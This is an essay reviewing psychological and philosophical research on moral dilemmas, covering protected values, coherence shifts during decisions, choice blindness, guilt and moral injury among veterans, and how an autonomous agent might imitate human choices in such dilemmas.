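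Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. In Johnny's case, the hospital might have spent the million dollars on better equipment, which could save other children. An administrator could easily make the same trade-off sound tragic instead of taboo by describing it as a choice between one child and several.

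### A weight or a rule

A large finite weight explains why people accept tiny risks, but it does not easily explain their choices when the same value is on both sides. *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) describes one such case from earlier work by Ritov and Baron. Opening a dam would save 20 species of fish upstream but kill two species downstream. Whatever weight someone gives each species, she should prefer losing two to losing 20. Yet people who said that killing fish was never permissible were less willing to open the dam, and some would not cause the loss of even one species to save all 20.

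Their refusals make more sense if they are protecting a rule against doing the killing. In another example from Baron and Leshner, people with a protected value for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would make no difference to the company or to anyone else. Concern for trees would not explain this view, because refusing to buy the shares would not save any trees.

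But most people don't apply the rule without limit. Baron and Leshner gave 63 people eight choices like the dam and asked for the largest loss they would cause to prevent a bigger one. Before any challenge, the groups' average answers were between 40% and 51% of the loss prevented. Someone who would cause at most 45 deaths to prevent 100 counts a death she causes as about 2.2 times as bad as one she allows. Participants who expressed more protected values set lower limits. There may also have been a few people who would cause no loss at all, which the averages wouldn't show.

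The rule also influences people more when they consider the act alone. In two of Bartels's experiments, participants evaluated decisions to harm a resource deliberately to prevent greater harm to it, and decisions to let the greater harm happen. When they judged one decision by itself, the more strongly they endorsed moral rules, the less they approved of doing harm. When they judged both decisions together, only the total harm affected their approval. Asking only whether it is acceptable to push the man may therefore make the rule seem more binding than asking people to compare pushing him with letting the five die.

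These results fit a rule against certain acts better than they fit an infinite weight on an outcome, though most people would break the rule if enough were at stake. It is harder to tell whether people who break it are weighing the act against its benefits at all. Bartels quotes the deontologist Fried, who held that it may be permissible to kill an innocent person to save a whole nation, but denied that this makes right and wrong a matter of degree. Someone who thinks like Fried would refuse to kill one person to save five or 50, but might agree to do it to save a nation. An experimenter who saw only those answers could not distinguish her from someone who puts a very large but finite weight on not killing.

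## How people become committed to one option

Leon Festinger, the psychologist who developed cognitive dissonance theory, held that people re-evaluate their options only after committing to one. They then come to see the chosen option as better and the rejected one as worse. If people instead settle a dilemma by growing attached to one side, the attachment should increase while they are still deciding.

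Most tests of the timing have measured beliefs instead of feelings, and most have used legal or consumer choices instead of moral dilemmas.

### Beliefs that shift before the verdict

In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) gave students in Los Angeles an invented libel case. An investor called Smith had posted a message online criticising Quest, a software company, which soon went bankrupt and sued him. Each side made six arguments, on questions such as whether the message was well founded, whether Smith had acted out of spite, and whether society should regulate online speech.

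The students rated their agreement with these arguments three times, from −5 to 5. The first time, before they had heard of the case, they rated similar claims about unrelated people and companies. They then read the case in the role of judge and rated the arguments again, but the researchers told them to put off deciding because another judge was about to rule on a similar case. Finally, they learned that the other ruling was not coming, gave a verdict and rated the arguments once more. Half the students stated a preliminary leaning just before the second ratings and half just after, in case stating it made them feel committed.

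The verdicts split almost evenly. The table shows, in points on the rating scale, how much more students agreed with Quest's position if they found for Quest than if they found for Smith. It includes two further experiments with different instructions.

| What students expected to do when they read the case | Students analysed | Gap before the case | Gap before the verdict | Gap after the verdict |
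|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide it, but later | 47 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Remember the arguments | 120 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Decide it, hear more about it, or explain it to someone | 157 | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

In the first experiment, about four-fifths of the growth in the gap came before the verdict, and it made no difference when students stated their leaning. Their views on the six points also became more consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when ratings rise and fall together, rose from −0.25 before the case to 0.74 before the verdict and 0.80 after it. The views of students who were only memorising the case, or preparing to explain it, shifted about as much as those of students who expected to judge it.

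Part of this shift may be reasonable, since someone who thinks Smith was spiteful has some reason to doubt his message. But students' views on whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system moved in the same direction, and whether he was spiteful has no bearing on that question.

Sorting people by their eventual choice can also make a shift appear where none took place. Chen and Risen raised this objection against studies of preferences, as Lee and Holyoak (2021) explain in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*. Suppose you slightly prefer nuts to crisps but happen to rate the crisps too high the first time. You then choose the nuts, and your second ratings are closer to what you really think. Your ratings seem to have moved towards your choice, although your preferences never changed. Later studies compared people who chose after the first rating and before the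 second with people who chose only after giving both, and found larger shifts in the first group. Lee and Holyoak found that after choosing a snack, people changed their ratings of both pleasure and nutrition to favour it, especially when the choice had been hard.

The objection doesn't easily explain why the students' views on six separate points became correlated. A more serious limitation is that Simon and colleagues left out the 17 of 341 students whose verdict differed from their earlier leaning. Those students could have shown whether a shift towards one side makes it harder to change to the other, which is part of what commitment means.

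### A network that settles on one side

Simon and colleagues explain the shifts with a network in which every option and every reason is a unit. Each unit's activation represents how far the person accepts that option or reason. Units that support each other have positive links, and rival units have negative ones. Because the links work in both directions, a reason strengthens the option it supports, and the option then strengthens the reason.

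A common rule for updating such a network, which the philosopher Paul Thagard used in his models, starts by multiplying the activation of each neighbouring unit by the weight of its link and adding up the results. This gives the unit's net input. If the net input is positive, the new activation is

a(t+1) = a(t)(1 − d) + net(max − a(t))

and if it is negative,

a(t+1) = a(t)(1 − d) + net(a(t) − min)

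The decay d pulls each activation back towards zero. The limits max and min are usually 1 and −1, and a unit's activation changes more slowly as it approaches either limit.

This example uses invented numbers. A woman must either protect or report her brother, who may have attacked a man in an alley. Loyalty (starting at 0.80) and the chance that he is innocent (starting at 0.50) favour protecting him. Justice for the victim and the risk of another attack (both starting at 0.50) favour reporting him. Each reason has a link of 0.1 with its option, and the two options have a link of −0.6 with each other. Each reason receives a constant outside input (0.4 for loyalty and 0.1 for the others), which would hold it at its starting value if it had no links. The decay is 0.1.

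Both options start with an activation of zero. In the first step, protecting receives 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.13 and reporting receives 0.10, and these inputs become their activations. In the second step, the options also inhibit each other. Protecting's net input is 0.13 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.07, so its activation rises to 0.13 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.87 = 0.18. Reporting's net input is 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.13 = 0.022, so its activation rises only to 0.11. From the third step, reporting's net input is negative and its activation begins to fall.

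| Step | Protect him | Report him | Loyalty | He may be innocent | Each reason to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.71 | −0.55 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 15 | 0.86 | −0.80 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Settled | 0.87 | −0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.14 |

She ends up more confident that her brother is innocent, although she has learned nothing new about what happened in the alley. Her loyalty strengthened the option of protecting him, and that option in turn strengthened her belief in his innocence. The reasons for reporting him lose most of their force but still count against her choice. In the simple accumulation model, the reasons keep the same strength throughout and only the total changes.

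The outcome depends on the starting values. If all four reasons started at 0.50 with equal inputs, both options would settle at about 0.15 and neither would win until something upset the balance.

### Whether feelings shift too

A unit in these equations could represent a feeling such as anger or sympathy just as well as a belief. Simon, Stenstrom and Read (2015) tested whether feelings shift along with beliefs in *The Coherence Effect*. In their first study, 178 adults read an ambiguous story about a couple, Jenny and Mark, and judged whether Jenny was committed to the relationship.

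Those who thought she wasn't were angrier with her (3.02 against 1.65 on a seven-point scale) and felt more sympathy for Mark (4.70 against 3.34). They were less keen for the couple to stay together (5.60 against 8.85 on an eleven-point scale). These differences accounted for 20%, 17% and 34% of the variation in the three ratings. Fear didn't differ between the groups, so the stories had not simply put some people in a worse mood.

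The researchers then changed one element of a case at a time to find out what caused what. One case was a murder trial, and the other two concerned Debbie, a student accused of cheating in an exam.

| Change in the case | Guilty verdicts | Anger at the accused (1–7) | Variation in anger explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyewitness is certain instead of unsure | 35% → 61% | 2.70 → 3.20 | 2% |
| A driver has killed Debbie's brother | 48% → 30% | 2.51 → 2.07 | 2% |
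| University has been too soft on cheats instead of too harsh | 39% → 59% | 2.17 → 2.83 | 3% |

The more confident eyewitness made participants angrier and made unrelated evidence seem more damning. The brother's death made them more sympathetic to Debbie and more willing to believe that she had crouched over her papers because of a bad back rather than to hide her notes.

The changes in feeling were small, however. News of the death raised sympathy by only about a third of a point, while guilty verdicts fell by 18 percentage points. Some participants may have wanted to spare a grieving student whatever they felt about her, and we can't tell from the ratings whether that or sympathy lowered the number of guilty verdicts. The drop is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded 47 people who had read about the death, nearly all for believing that a tragedy makes cheating more likely,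 but didn't ask the comparison group about that belief. With those 47 included, guilty verdicts would have been 36% instead of 30%, still well below the comparison group's 48%.

Simon and colleagues also built networks of the two cheating cases. The differences between conditions in the networks correlated at 0.68 and 0.86 with the differences in people's answers. These correlations are limited evidence because they rested on only a handful of measures and the researchers had decided in advance which feelings supported which verdict. The networks show that this mechanism could produce the results, but others might too.

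The main gap in this evidence on commitment is when participants reported their feelings. They rated their beliefs before and after the case in the first two studies, but reported their feelings only once, after reading everything. By then their feelings matched their conclusions, which one would expect whether the feelings grew during the decision or followed it. The rating closest to attachment was how much people wanted a particular outcome, but it doesn't show whether they would have found it hard to change sides, and nobody gave them a reason to.

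### Shifts in moral beliefs

In *Deontological Coherence*, Holyoak and Powell (2016) apply the same idea to morality. They propose that ordinary moral reasoning is about rights and duties, which people treat as flexible constraints. When duties conflict, people adjust their feelings and their views of the duties and facts until most of these support one judgment. In *Moral Coherence Processes*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto likewise see little reason to think that moral judgments involve fundamentally different psychological processes from other judgments.

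In a trial, both sides' arguments bear on the same facts, so believing that the defendant is innocent gives you some reason to doubt the evidence against him. The values in a moral dilemma don't seem to work like this. Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham (2024), in *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs*, point out that choosing to volunteer for one charity isn't normally a reason to think less of the others.

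People may make a dilemma easier by changing their beliefs about the facts. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) found that people who considered a sacrifice immoral also tended to expect less good from it. Someone who thinks it wrong to push the man off the footbridge may come to doubt that his body would stop the trolley, and so feel less torn. Moral views do seem to influence factual beliefs, because reading essays about whether capital punishment is right in itself changed what Liu and Ditto's participants believed about its drawbacks and benefits. The correlation alone couldn't show this, since people might object to a sacrifice because they doubt it would work.

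Runagall-McNaull and colleagues asked 251 people in Britain to imagine leading a developing country and deciding whether to approve a coal mine. One adviser made seven claims for the mine, and another made seven against it. Some claims were factual, such as how many jobs the mine would create, and others were about values, such as whether the environment or human welfare should come first. Participants rated their belief in each of the 14 claims before and after deciding.

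Participants decided against the mine by 132 to 118, and the two groups' beliefs moved further apart, each toward its own decision. The effect was large (a partial eta squared of about 0.31, where 0.14 is conventionally large). Still, people's overall positions before and after correlated at 0.74, so most of them adjusted their views without abandoning them. The researchers averaged the factual and value claims together, so it is unclear how much the values themselves moved.

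A second study, with 600 students in Melbourne, tested what causes the shift. Beliefs polarised in a group that repeated the original procedure and in another that rated the claims for the second time before being asked for a decision. They did not polarise in a third group, which read about the country's coal, environment and poverty without having to trade one concern off against another, or in a fourth, which read about the history of pasta. So people seem to need a conflict for their beliefs to shift, but they don't need to announce a decision. The libel case fits this, because even the students who were only memorising it read two opposing sides.

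A dilemma can also change a person's principles. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, gave people a case in which nearly everyone rejects the act that would do the most good. Afterwards, participants agreed less with a utilitarian principle they had strongly endorsed, and still did several hours later. This suggests that a particular judgment can alter a general value, but the change came after participants had judged the case, so it doesn't show what they thought while deciding.

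The moral studies therefore only partly answer whether people grow attached to an option while deciding. People facing a moral trade-off come to see one side as better supported, and this can happen before anyone asks for their answer, although some may already have decided privately. They may also become emotionally attached to that side, but this is an inference from the cases of Jenny, Debbie and the murder suspect, in which people judged what somebody else had done. None of these experiments tracked feelings and conflict together while a person worked through a moral dilemma.

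### Defending an answer one did not give

People who are strongly attached to an answer should notice when somebody swaps it for the opposite one. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with a trick questionnaire. They asked 160 people in Sweden how much they agreed with a series of moral statements, some about general principles and others about current controversies. A strip of paper on the form then came away unseen and reversed the meaning of two statements, so that somebody who had agreed that an act was permissible now appeared to have agreed that it was forbidden. The researchers asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including the altered ones.

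Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many gave clear arguments for the position they had just rejected. This effect, known as choice blindness, suggests that answering a moral question does not always leave people firmly attached to their answer.

Some people may have noticed the change but been too polite to say so, or assumed they had misread the statement the first time. Nothing depended on their survey answers either. Sartre's student would presumably have noticed if someone had told him he had chosen to go to England when he had chosen to stay with his mother. The experiment is therefore better evidence about opinions on moral questions than about decisions people have agonised over.

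It also seems to conflict with Stanley and colleagues' finding that people rarely change a decision about a dilemma when they read reasons against it. Both findings can be true if people defend whatever they believe their own answer to be. They would then resist arguments for changing their answer, but would defend a different one if the record showed it as theirs.

Defending an answer may even create some of the attachment to it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg et al., 2018) used a similar trick with political opinions. People who accepted a reversed answer as their own moved towards it, and the change was still detectable a week later. The change was considerably larger among those who had also argued for the answer. They had originally chosen the opposite position, so they couldn't have grown attached to this one while deciding.

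### Judging two dilemmas together

Considering a second dilemma can also make a person less committed to an answer. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren et al., 2016) found that people who considered the switch and footbridge cases at the same time gave more consistent answers than people who considered them separately.

If the second case were added to a network, "five lives matter more than one" would support acting in both cases and "do not kill" would count against acting in both, so it would be harder to settle on opposite answers. The network doesn't determine which answer would change, since a person can become consistent by accepting both sacrifices or by refusing both.

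Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, found that the effect of seeing trolley cases side by side depends on what people already believe. She asked 336 participants about their general moral views and about trolley cases. Seeing the cases side by side moderated the judgments only of people who thought consequences are what matter. For someone who thinks it matters how a person dies, as Thomson did, the two cases really are different, so judging them differently is not inconsistent.

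How strongly a person is attached to an answer seems to depend partly on which other questions she is considering. The attachment may still be strong when she considers one case by itself, and people usually face real dilemmas one at a time.

### Emotions that bind

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can benefit people by committing them in advance to act against their later interests. Suppose someone steals your $200 briefcase, and taking him to court would cost you $300 in lost earnings. If you only consider the money, you will let it go, and a thief who knows this can steal from you safely. If he knows that theft enrages you and that you will go to court anyway, he will leave your briefcase alone. Guilt can work in a similar way, because others will trust you with money if they know that cheating them would make you miserable.

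For this to work, the emotion has to keep you on your course even when you would gain by leaving it, and other people have to be able to recognise the emotion. Research on moral dilemmas gives some support for the second condition. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments*, found that people considered those who refused to sacrifice one person for several more trustworthy, and also trusted them more in games with money. But participants learned only what the other person had answered. Someone without the emotion could easily give the same answer, so the participants' trust doesn't show that those who refused were bound by any feeling.

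The first part is closer to the claim that people stick with a choice because they are attached to it, but the trust studies did not offer anyone a reward for abandoning their choice.

Even if Frank is right, his account better explains how people resist temptation than how they resolve a dilemma. The angry owner of the briefcase knows what he wants to do. In a dilemma, the binding emotions can favor both options, as they did for Sartre's student, so something else has to determine which one a person chooses.

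### Commitment by will

In the philosopher Ruth Chang's account, commitment doesn't require feelings. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), she argues that sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they aren't equally good. Suppose you can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher. If the two careers were equally good, an extra $500 a year for the lawyer should settle the matter, but it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par". The reasons you already have don't decide between them, but you can still commit to one by putting your will behind it, which gives you a new reason to choose it.

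Chang's account is partly about what reasons people really have, which no experiment can settle. But it also suggests that people can commit to an option without changing their minds about the facts, as they do in a coherence shift. Someone could approve the coal mine and stand by her decision because she has made it her own, while still thinking that the mine would do as much damage as she feared. In a coherence shift, she would come to think that the damage would be smaller.

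The coal-mine study found shifts of the second kind, and the libel case shows that they can happen even when people have no decision to make and so nothing to will. Although the students judging that case split almost evenly, most were at least moderately confident in their verdict. By the time they decided, few seem to have felt that the reasons left the verdict open. That doesn't rule out commitment by will, since the researchers never asked about it and a minority could have decided this way without it showing in the averages.

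A direct test could use two options that someone is torn between, such as aid programmes that would help different people. Researchers would first make one programme slightly better, to check that the improvement doesn't settle the choice. After she had chosen, they would offer the same improvement to the programme she rejected and ask her to rate all the original reasons again. If she kept to her choice and her ratings hadn't changed, that would favour Chang's account. If her ratings had shifted towards her choice, a coherence shift could explain why she kept to it. Asking her at every stage how she felt about each programme would also show whether she had become emotionally attached to one, and whether that happened before or after she chose.

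## Guilt and regret after the choice

A person can be firmly committed to one option and still feel bad about the other. Suppose Sartre's student joins the Free French. He may never seriously think of turning back and still be left with moral residue, in this case years of guilt about leaving his mother.

### What guilt can prove

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that an obligation can leave a remainder even when another outweighs it. He contrasted conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs. If you think your train leaves at eleven and then learn that it leaves at ten, you drop the old belief entirely. But when the student decides that he ought to fight, he still owes his mother something that he doesn't give her.

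Some philosophers go further and argue from guilt that there are ultimate dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral dilemmas sets out the argument, whose best-known proponents are Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus. On this argument, the student will feel guilty whether he leaves or stays, and his guilt will be appropriate either way. Guilt is appropriate only when a person has done something wrong, so the student does wrong whichever he chooses.

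Critics reply that this assumes what it sets out to prove. Guilt includes the belief that one has done wrong, while regret does not. Edmund Santurri's example is an army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg to save his life, with too little anaesthetic. She will bitterly regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think she acted wrongly. Both sides agree that the student should feel bad about his mother. But anyone who says he should feel guilt, and not just regret, is already assuming that he has wronged her. The strength of the feeling doesn't settle the question, because regret can be as intense as guilt.

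Other critics argue that guilt can be appropriate without wrongdoing. In one example, a boy on a sled skids under a car and dies. The driver feels guilty, although he was careful and could not have seen the boy. Strictly speaking, he has nothing to feel guilty about. But if he calmly said so and added that he owed the parents no apology, most of us would find it hard to believe that anyone could be so detached about having killed a child.

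One explanation is that moral emotions are automatic, so people tend to feel guilty whenever they do something that is normally wrong, even if it was justified this time. This would fit the experiment in which people recoiled from firing a gun they knew was fake. It would explain the guilt without implying that the act was wrong. The guilt may also be useful. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane note that many utilitarians would approve of some reluctance to let civilians die, because reluctant people tend to bring about better consequences overall, even if they should overcome the reluctance in a particular case. The same could be said of guilt, since someone who could stop feeling guilty whenever they had a good excuse would probably find excuses too easily.

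These replies seem to defeat the proof, though they don't show that ultimate dilemmas are impossible. They also don't refute Williams's more modest claim. The student's duty to his mother can still matter after he has rightly decided against it.

### Feeling bad and wishing one had chosen otherwise

Psychologists distinguish affective regret (feeling bad about a decision) from cognitive regret (thinking about how it might have gone differently and wishing one had decided otherwise). Moral residue is affective regret with little or no cognitive regret. The soldier who left the injured civilians behind may keep blaming himself without concluding that he should have stayed.

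*(How) Do you regret killing one to save five?* (Goldstein-Greenwood, Conway and colleagues, 2020) compared people who made, or imagined making, the decision to kill one person in a sacrificial dilemma with people who refused or imagined refusing. Those who accepted the sacrifice reliably expressed more affective regret (they felt worse about their decision) and sometimes expressed less cognitive regret (they were less inclined to change it).

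The researchers consider this consistent with dual-process theory. But a person who accepted the sacrifice without reasoning about it might also feel worse about killing someone than she would have about letting others die. The finding about cognitive regret is also weaker because the difference did not appear every time.

In Pletti and colleagues' switch-type dilemmas, participants associated more regret with letting the group die. This seems to be the opposite result, but most of them had chosen the sacrifice. When they imagined having let the group die, they were imagining a choice they thought was mistaken, so they had reason to wish they had chosen differently. A single rating of "regret" can't separate that wish from the distress of someone who believes she chose correctly.

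### Seeing the other side

In *Choice processes and their post-decisional consequences in morally conflicting decisions*, Krosch, Figner and Weber (2012) investigated why some people expect to worry more than others after the same choice. They gave 63 adults two scenarios based on interviews with Canadian peacekeepers. In one, hundreds of people fleeing a bombardment want to enter your camp. Headquarters forbids it, because sheltering them would make your unit look partial and thousands more would follow. In the other, a friend under your command has secretly sent soldiers to protect one faction. You can have him court-martialled, as the rules require, or reprimand him privately.

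Thirty-one participants let the refugees in and 32 turned them away. Thirty-seven chose the private reprimand and 26 chose the court martial. Participants then rated how hard the choice had been and how often they would worry that they had decided wrongly if it were real. They also rated how likely they would be to rely on approaches such as acting out of care for others, following their gut feelings, sticking to their role or protecting their own interests.

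The researchers used the participants' choices to work out which option each approach favoured. Participants who relied more on acting with honour and integrity, for instance, tended to let the refugees in, but also to court-martial the friend. In both scenarios, whichever option participants chose, those who relied more on approaches favouring the other option tended to report more difficulty and worry. The correlations were between 0.33 and 0.46, so this reliance accounted for about 11% to 21% of the variation.

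Krosch and colleagues combined difficulty and worry into one score because the two measures were closely related, so the correlations don't show how much of the effect concerns the aftermath. Participants also rated the approaches after choosing, so someone who had struggled might have inferred that she had seen both sides. The researchers recorded skin conductance, which rises with bodily arousal, as a check that did not depend on what people said. Among those who let the refugees in, people who relied more on military considerations were more aroused while deciding (r = 0.40), but the other groups showed no clear sign of this effect.

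The question about how often people would worry that they had made the wrong decision is also limited, because such worry is closer to doubt than to guilt. A participant who was certain she had to turn the refugees away, but expected to feel guilty about it, could truthfully have answered "never".

### What veterans describe

Nobody is hurt in experiments like these, and participants can stop thinking about the dilemma when they leave. Research on moral injury deals with people who can't stop thinking about what happened. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Moral Injury* (Litz and Kerig, 2019) defines moral injury as "transgressive harms and the outcomes of those experiences". The harm may come from doing, witnessing or suffering something that violates a person's deepest moral convictions.

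Clinicians developed the idea of moral injury partly because post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) did not seem to cover such cases. The standard definition of PTSD requires exposure to death, serious injury or sexual violence, and most accounts of it focus on fear. Moral injury centres on guilt, shame and anger, although the two often occur together and both can cause nightmares and depression. The review *Moral Injury and PTSD* reports that people generally feel guilt and shame over events they were responsible for, and anger and distrust when others were responsible. Only some moral injury is therefore moral residue, since a soldier whose commander betrayed him may be morally injured without having faced a dilemma.

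In *Toward an interdisciplinary conceptualization of moral injury*, the anthropologist Tine Molendijk (2018) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to dilemmas. She says they treat a person's morality as a harmonious set of beliefs, when people always have several moral commitments that may conflict. Her evidence comes from 80 interviews with Dutch veterans who had served in Srebrenica, in Uruzgan in Afghanistan, or in both. She conducted half of the interviews, and the Dutch Veterans Institute had recorded the rest for a life-history project.

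Demaree-Cotton and Kahane quote a veteran who remembered more terrified refugees arriving than his compound could hold. He used a wheelbarrow to bring in people who had collapsed. He said that "you can't choose between one human life and another human life," and that whatever you do is therefore wrong. He seems to have experienced an ultimate dilemma, though he also said he did what he could.

In *Oude en nieuwe rituelen voor Moral Injury* ("Old and new rituals for moral injury"), Molendijk (2017) tells the story of Niels, a military nurse in Afghanistan. An old man in sandals had walked through the snow all night to find help for his grandson, whose burns were infected. Niels gave the boy oxygen and put him on a drip, but saw that he would not survive without a hospital. Heavy snow had left few helicopters available. Then Niels was ordered to find a Taliban fighter and had to disconnect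 the boy. He had sworn one oath as a nurse and another as a soldier, and he obeyed the order.

Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe Niels as feeling guilty although he believes he made the best decision. Molendijk's longer account is less clear-cut. Niels told her that he blames himself, and that saving the boy might have changed how the local families saw the soldiers, when winning them over was one of the mission's aims. That sounds like cognitive regret. But in a book about his service, he wrote that he had done his utmost and acted from pure ideals, yet still could not make peace with himself in bed at night. He seems sure that he acted in good faith but unsure that he chose correctly, and he does not separate the two kinds of regret as neatly as a questionnaire can.

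The interviews show that such suffering exists, but not how common it is or how much of it the choice itself caused. The veterans were recalling events from years earlier, and those who had served in Bosnia had also faced public condemnation at home, which could produce guilt or deepen it. Talking about a decision may also increase regret. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues found that people felt more regret when the researchers drew attention to some of the options they had not taken. Those experiments did not involve moral dilemmas, but an interviewer who asks a veteran about the people he turned away similarly draws attention to an option he did not take.

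A better study would follow people who regularly face these choices, such as doctors who must decide which patient gets the last intensive-care bed. Researchers could ask them soon after each decision whether they thought it was right and how they felt about it, and ask again months later. Comparing each doctor's difficult decisions with their routine ones would help separate the effect of the dilemma from the strain of the job.

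Even severe guilt after a dilemma is not necessarily a symptom of illness. Litz and Walker (2025) warn researchers against treating ordinary moral challenges as abnormal. Sartre's student might need treatment if guilt stopped him from eating or sleeping, but his concern for his mother would still be worth keeping.

### Guilt in someone who is committed

Moral residue could persist after a coherence shift, which should leave people with less doubt about their choice, because people can become more certain of a choice without feeling any better about it. A coherence shift might reduce the student's cognitive regret by persuading him that the Free French needed him, while his distress about his mother stayed the same. The people who accepted the sacrifice in Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues' research showed roughly this combination. But nobody seems to have measured a coherence shift and the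 two kinds of regret in the same people, so this explanation remains a guess.

If it is right, researchers can't measure commitment by the absence of guilt, because someone can feel terrible about an option and still be unwilling to abandon it. Residue also counts against one version of the idea that emotional commitment settles dilemmas, in which attachment to the chosen side replaces attachment to the other. The student would have no reason to feel guilty about his mother if he had stopped caring about her. His attachment to the Free French may have grown stronger than his attachment to her, or he may have joined them without either attachment changing much.

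### Apology, repair and avoidance

A person who feels she has failed someone may apologise, explain herself or try to make up for it. Philosophers have pointed out that this can be appropriate even if she did nothing wrong. W. D. Ross thought that someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the person she promised. Simon Blackburn applied a similar idea to cases with no moral conflict. A coach who rightly picks one player for the team may still encourage and advise the one she left out.

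Some societies have expected repair even after acts they considered justified. Molendijk describes how Christian warriors in the first millennium had to do penance when they came home, by fasting, reciting psalms or staying away from church. The penance could last a year for each enemy killed. People thought that even a necessary war left these men in need of cleansing, though they did not regard them as murderers. After Mozambique's civil war ended in 1992, returning soldiers in some communities used a grain pestle to act out what they had done, and washed and drank herbal mixtures before the village welcomed them back.

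Dutch veterans have invented their own versions. Some speak to school classes or write books, as Niels did. Others have gone back to Srebrenica for the annual peace march, which follows in reverse the route thousands of refugees took after the town fell. They gave Molendijk several reasons, including solidarity with the local people and a wish to take responsibility and express regret. In *Navigating Moral Injury and the Search for Recognition*, Gilhuis and Molendijk (2025) studied Dutch peacekeepers who returned to Lebanon to repair broken relationships, and found that the trips could help them heal but also be counterproductive.

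These accounts describe what veterans did and the reasons they gave, but they don't establish that repair reduces guilt, or that guilt over a dilemma led people to attempt it. The finding that student activists became keener to volunteer after considering taboo deals is closer to a measured effect, but the students had only read about the deals and had not chosen anything. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane say future research should investigate responses such as making amends and trying to prevent similar situations.

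Buchanan, Summerville and colleagues (2016), in *The Regret Elements Scale*, developed a questionnaire that measures the two kinds of regret separately. They associate affective regret with harmful emotional outcomes, and cognitive regret with useful preparation for the future. If the same is true after moral dilemmas, people who feel terrible but would choose the same again may suffer without learning much. That would be unsurprising, since someone who thinks she chose correctly has no better choice to prepare for. She could still try to avoid having to choose again, for instance by asking for more helicopters before the next patrol.

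Avoidance could also take a less helpful form, such as leaving the job or staying away from other people. Researchers have linked morally injurious experiences to social withdrawal, but withdrawal is also common in depression, and people with PTSD avoid reminders of the trauma. A nurse who leaves the army after a tour like Niels's might be trying never to face such a choice again, or might be unable to bear the sound of helicopters.

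## What "act as a human would" can mean for an agent

To build an autonomous agent (a system that acts without step-by-step instructions) that handles a dilemma as Niels did, a designer must first decide what to copy. Niels obeyed the order and disconnected the boy, but later wondered whether he had chosen well. Another nurse might have refused.

"Act as a human would" could mean making the choice most people make, or the choice a particular person would make. It could also mean deciding by the process people use, including their hesitation and mistakes. Or the designer may want the choice people would accept from a machine, which could differ from the one they would accept from a person.

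### One dilemma, four answers

In Tinghög and colleagues' hospital case, a night watchman can divert deadly fumes from three patients to one. Of the participants who had to wait before answering, 55% thought it right to divert the fumes. An agent in the watchman's place that copies the majority would divert them every time.

The watchman may have been among the 45% who would leave the fumes alone. If so, an agent built to choose as he would leaves them alone every time, and three patients die.

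An agent that copies the human process could either act or not act in the same dilemma. In the accumulation model, someone whose reasons only slightly favour acting might act 55% of the time. An agent that worked this way could kill one patient to save three tonight, then let three die tomorrow in identical circumstances.

If the designer wants a choice that people would accept from a machine, the agent should perhaps wake the doctor on duty and let her decide, because many people don't want machines to make such decisions. If she doesn't answer, the agent has to decide, and the evidence on what people would want it to do is mixed.

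The survey figure also doesn't describe anyone's decision process. The result would be 55% whether every participant were nearly undecided or 55% would always divert the fumes and the rest never would. Researchers need many answers from each person to tell these two cases apart.

*When I Choose for You* (Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) collected 42 answers from each of 20 people, who chose on behalf of a research assistant sitting beside them. One dilemma was whether to tell a dying patient the truth. Choices varied more between dilemmas than between people. The researchers estimate that in a dilemma that splits people evenly, someone one standard deviation more inclined than average to follow rules would choose the rule-based answer 63% of the time. In a dilemma one standard deviation further toward the rule-based answer, an average person would choose it 80% of the time. This suggests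 that knowing the dilemma helps more than knowing the person, but the sample was tiny. The statistical model also gave each person only one general leaning, so it could not distinguish between two people who follow rules equally often but disagree about lying.

Sometimes a person's choice doesn't exist yet. An agent choosing for Sartre's student could ask how much he loved his mother, but Sartre thought only the student's own choice could settle that.

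### What the Moral Machine collected

The Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars, is the largest attempt to find out what most people would choose. Visitors see two pictures of an unavoidable accident and pick the outcome they prefer. For example, the car either drives on and kills a pedestrian or swerves into a barrier and kills its passenger. MFG Robots' *Who Should Self‑Driving Cars Sacrifice*, an article on a trade site, reports more than 40 million responses. The pictures vary in the number of people at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they are obeying the law. Some include pets.

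Visitors tended to save the larger group, the young and the law-abiding. The strength of these preferences varied by country, and people in Japan and China, for example, were more inclined than others to spare the old.

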